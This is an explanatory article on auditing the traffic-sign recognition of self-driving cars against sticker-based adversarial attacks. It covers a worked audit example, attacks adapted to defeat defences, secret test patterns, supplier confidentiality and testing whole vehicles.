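The defence compared the output of two object detectors with satellite positioning and a map of expected stop signs. If these sources disagreed in a suspicious way, the car alerted the driver and handed over control. The attacker scored highest by making the car miss the sign without an alert, and lost points for changes that people would notice.

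For comparison, the researchers also tested a dummy defence that never gave an alert. The real defence and the dummy scored about the same on some of the altered signs. A fixed test that happened to contain only those signs would have made a working defence look no better than having no defence.

The team then used a search program to choose each new sign based on earlier results. After 150 attempts, it had not found one that defeated the real defence. Each simulation took about an hour, and the two experiments together took more than ten days.

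To check the simulation, the researchers printed three of the altered signs and drove a real vehicle towards them in a car park. The real scores differed from the simulated ones, but the signs ranked in the same order. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since three signs would rank in the same order by chance one time in six.

### A worked test of a sign reader

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a production car can read a 50 km/h sign that someone has altered. A simple test might have these rules.

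- **Attacker:** someone with a printer who owns the same model of car and can watch its display, but doesn't have its software.
- **Allowed change:** black or white stickers on up to 10% of the sign's face. At least 38 of 40 people must still read the sign as 50.
- **Trials:** 20 sticker patterns, with three passes each at 50 km/h. The car also passes 20 signs with stickers of the same size in random positions, three times each.
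- **Measure:** a pattern succeeds if the car shows a wrong limit, or none, on at least two of its three passes. The auditor records separately how often the car shows 80.
- **Pass mark:** no more than one of the 20 patterns may succeed.

The panel of 40 people makes the test fair by showing whether an attack also fools humans. Ma and colleagues found that 68% of people took one earlier attack, a false sign containing the word "STOP", for a real stop sign. It would be unfair to fail a car for the same mistake. The random stickers are a control. If they cause errors as often as the designed patterns do, the car has a general problem with dirty or damaged signs.

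In the first round, the auditor designs the patterns using a freely available recognition model. If, for example, six of the 20 succeed and none of the random patterns do, the car fails.

The manufacturer adds a filter that blurs small, high-contrast marks before the software classifies the sign. The auditor repeats the test with the same 20 patterns, which consist mainly of thin strips. The filter removes most of their effect, so only one still works and the car passes.

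For the third round, the manufacturer gives the auditor access to the software, and the auditor designs new patterns with the filter in mind. If x is the original sign, δ the stickers, f the classifier and g the filter, the auditor no longer looks for stickers that maximise

error of f(x + δ)

but for stickers that maximise

error of f(g(x + δ))

under the same 10% limit. This search favours broad patches that survive the blurring. Seven of the 20 new patterns succeed, and the car fails again.

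| Round | Car | Patterns | Successful | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | Original | 6 of 20 | Fail |
| 2 | With filter | Original | 1 of 20 | Pass |
| 3 | With filter | Redesigned to defeat the filter | 7 of 20 | Fail |

These figures are invented, but they illustrate a familiar risk with defences against known attacks. The filter improved the car's test results without making it any safer from someone who knew about the filter. The attacker in the rules doesn't have the software, so the third round is harsher than the threat it represents. It stands in for the weeks that a patient attacker could spend watching the display and trying new stickers. The auditor should report it separately from the first two rounds.

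A real experiment has so far reached only the second round. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a 35 mph sign with two printed bars covering about 19% of its face. Four ordinary classifiers, each tested at four distances, read it correctly in 6 of 16 cases. After training with a new method, they read it correctly in 12. The researchers designed the bars using other, fixed models, and left testing against attackers with direct access to the improved classifiers for future work. They photographed the sign from at most 4.6 metres away, which a car at 35 mph covers in about 0.3 seconds.

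The pass mark in the worked test is lenient too. If one pattern in 20 works, an attacker who tries 20 independent designs has a 64% chance of finding at least one that does:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

Twenty patterns are also a small sample. If one pattern in ten would fool a car, the car still has a 39% chance of passing. A pattern that fools the car on one pass in five would usually not count as a success, even though it would mislead about 200 of every 1,000 such cars that drove past. The number of attempts needed to find a working pattern would therefore be a better headline result than the share of signs read correctly.

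### Dated attacks and tuned cars

A regulation shouldn't prescribe particular attack patterns, because any list of them soon becomes outdated. The rules of the worked test would last longer, because they specify what the attacker may do and leave the auditor to find the most effective attack. Fernández Llorca and colleagues also propose repeating the audit after a significant change to the model or an advance in attack methods. Frequent software updates could make this expensive, so an authority would have to decide which updates require a new audit.

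Manufacturers might also train their software on known attacks. Fernández Llorca and colleagues consider this a pressing problem because auditors have a limited number of ready-made attacks. The largest software library in their survey contained 41 attacks of this type in December 2023, and manufacturers can download it too. Reimplementing attacks from research papers would add variety, but a coding mistake could make a weak car look robust.

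One proposal is to keep the audit tests secret. An authority could publish the rules and the scoring, keep the patterns secret until the test is over, and then show the manufacturer the ones that worked, so that the manufacturer could still challenge a bad result. The auditor would need new patterns for the next test, but would have to design them for each car anyway.

### Trade secrets

Full access to a perception model could expose years of expensive work, which may belong to a supplier. This problem didn't arise in the German pilot, because its team built the network itself from public data.

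The auditor could keep the results confidential and either work on the supplier's premises or send the supplier the attack software and receive only the altered images and scores. Sending the software would protect the model better, but the auditor would have to check that the supplier ran the attack on the version of the model it installs in cars.

If a supplier refused access, auditors could still test its system without it. The test would be less thorough, but closer to what a real attacker could do. Fernández Llorca and colleagues warn that even with full access, a white-box attack can miss weaknesses if the auditor doesn't adapt it properly to the model.

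### Few known incidents

Organisations that tested keyless entry could point to a real form of car theft. Fernández Llorca and colleagues acknowledge that perception attacks have no comparable record, which makes it hard to write a realistic threat model. An authority with limited money could reasonably prioritise ordinary hacking. An altered sign affects only the cars that pass it, whereas, according to heise online's *BSI*, researchers combined twelve flaws in one manufacturer's infotainment systems to install malware over Bluetooth, and an estimated 1.4 million vehicles were affected.

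This argument is convincing against an expensive test, but less so against a small one. One round of the worked example has 120 passes and would take about six hours at the pace of the rooftop tests. Dede and colleagues also warn that organisations often recognise the importance of security only after an incident, and a perception attack may be mistaken for an ordinary error.

### From a component to the whole car

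As the rooftop tests showed, a bad result for a classifier may mean little for the car. A car can also fail even though each part passes its own test, if an attack exploits the way the parts work together. Fernández Llorca and colleagues note that there has been little research on auditing systems with several AI components.

They describe two approaches. An auditor can test each component alone, then in larger and larger combinations, as engineers do with other car software. Or the auditor can start with the complete system and examine the components only if it fails. The second approach is quicker, but it doesn't help the auditor find an attack that works.

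For a sign reader, it would make sense to combine tests of the classifier with tests of the whole car. The auditor could search for patterns on the classifier, where thousands of attempts are practical, then print the most effective ones and drive the car past them. Only the result on the car would count towards the pass mark. If the classifier failed but the car passed, the auditor should also record what corrected the mistake. If the map corrected it, the car might still misread an altered sign at roadworks that the map doesn't yet show.
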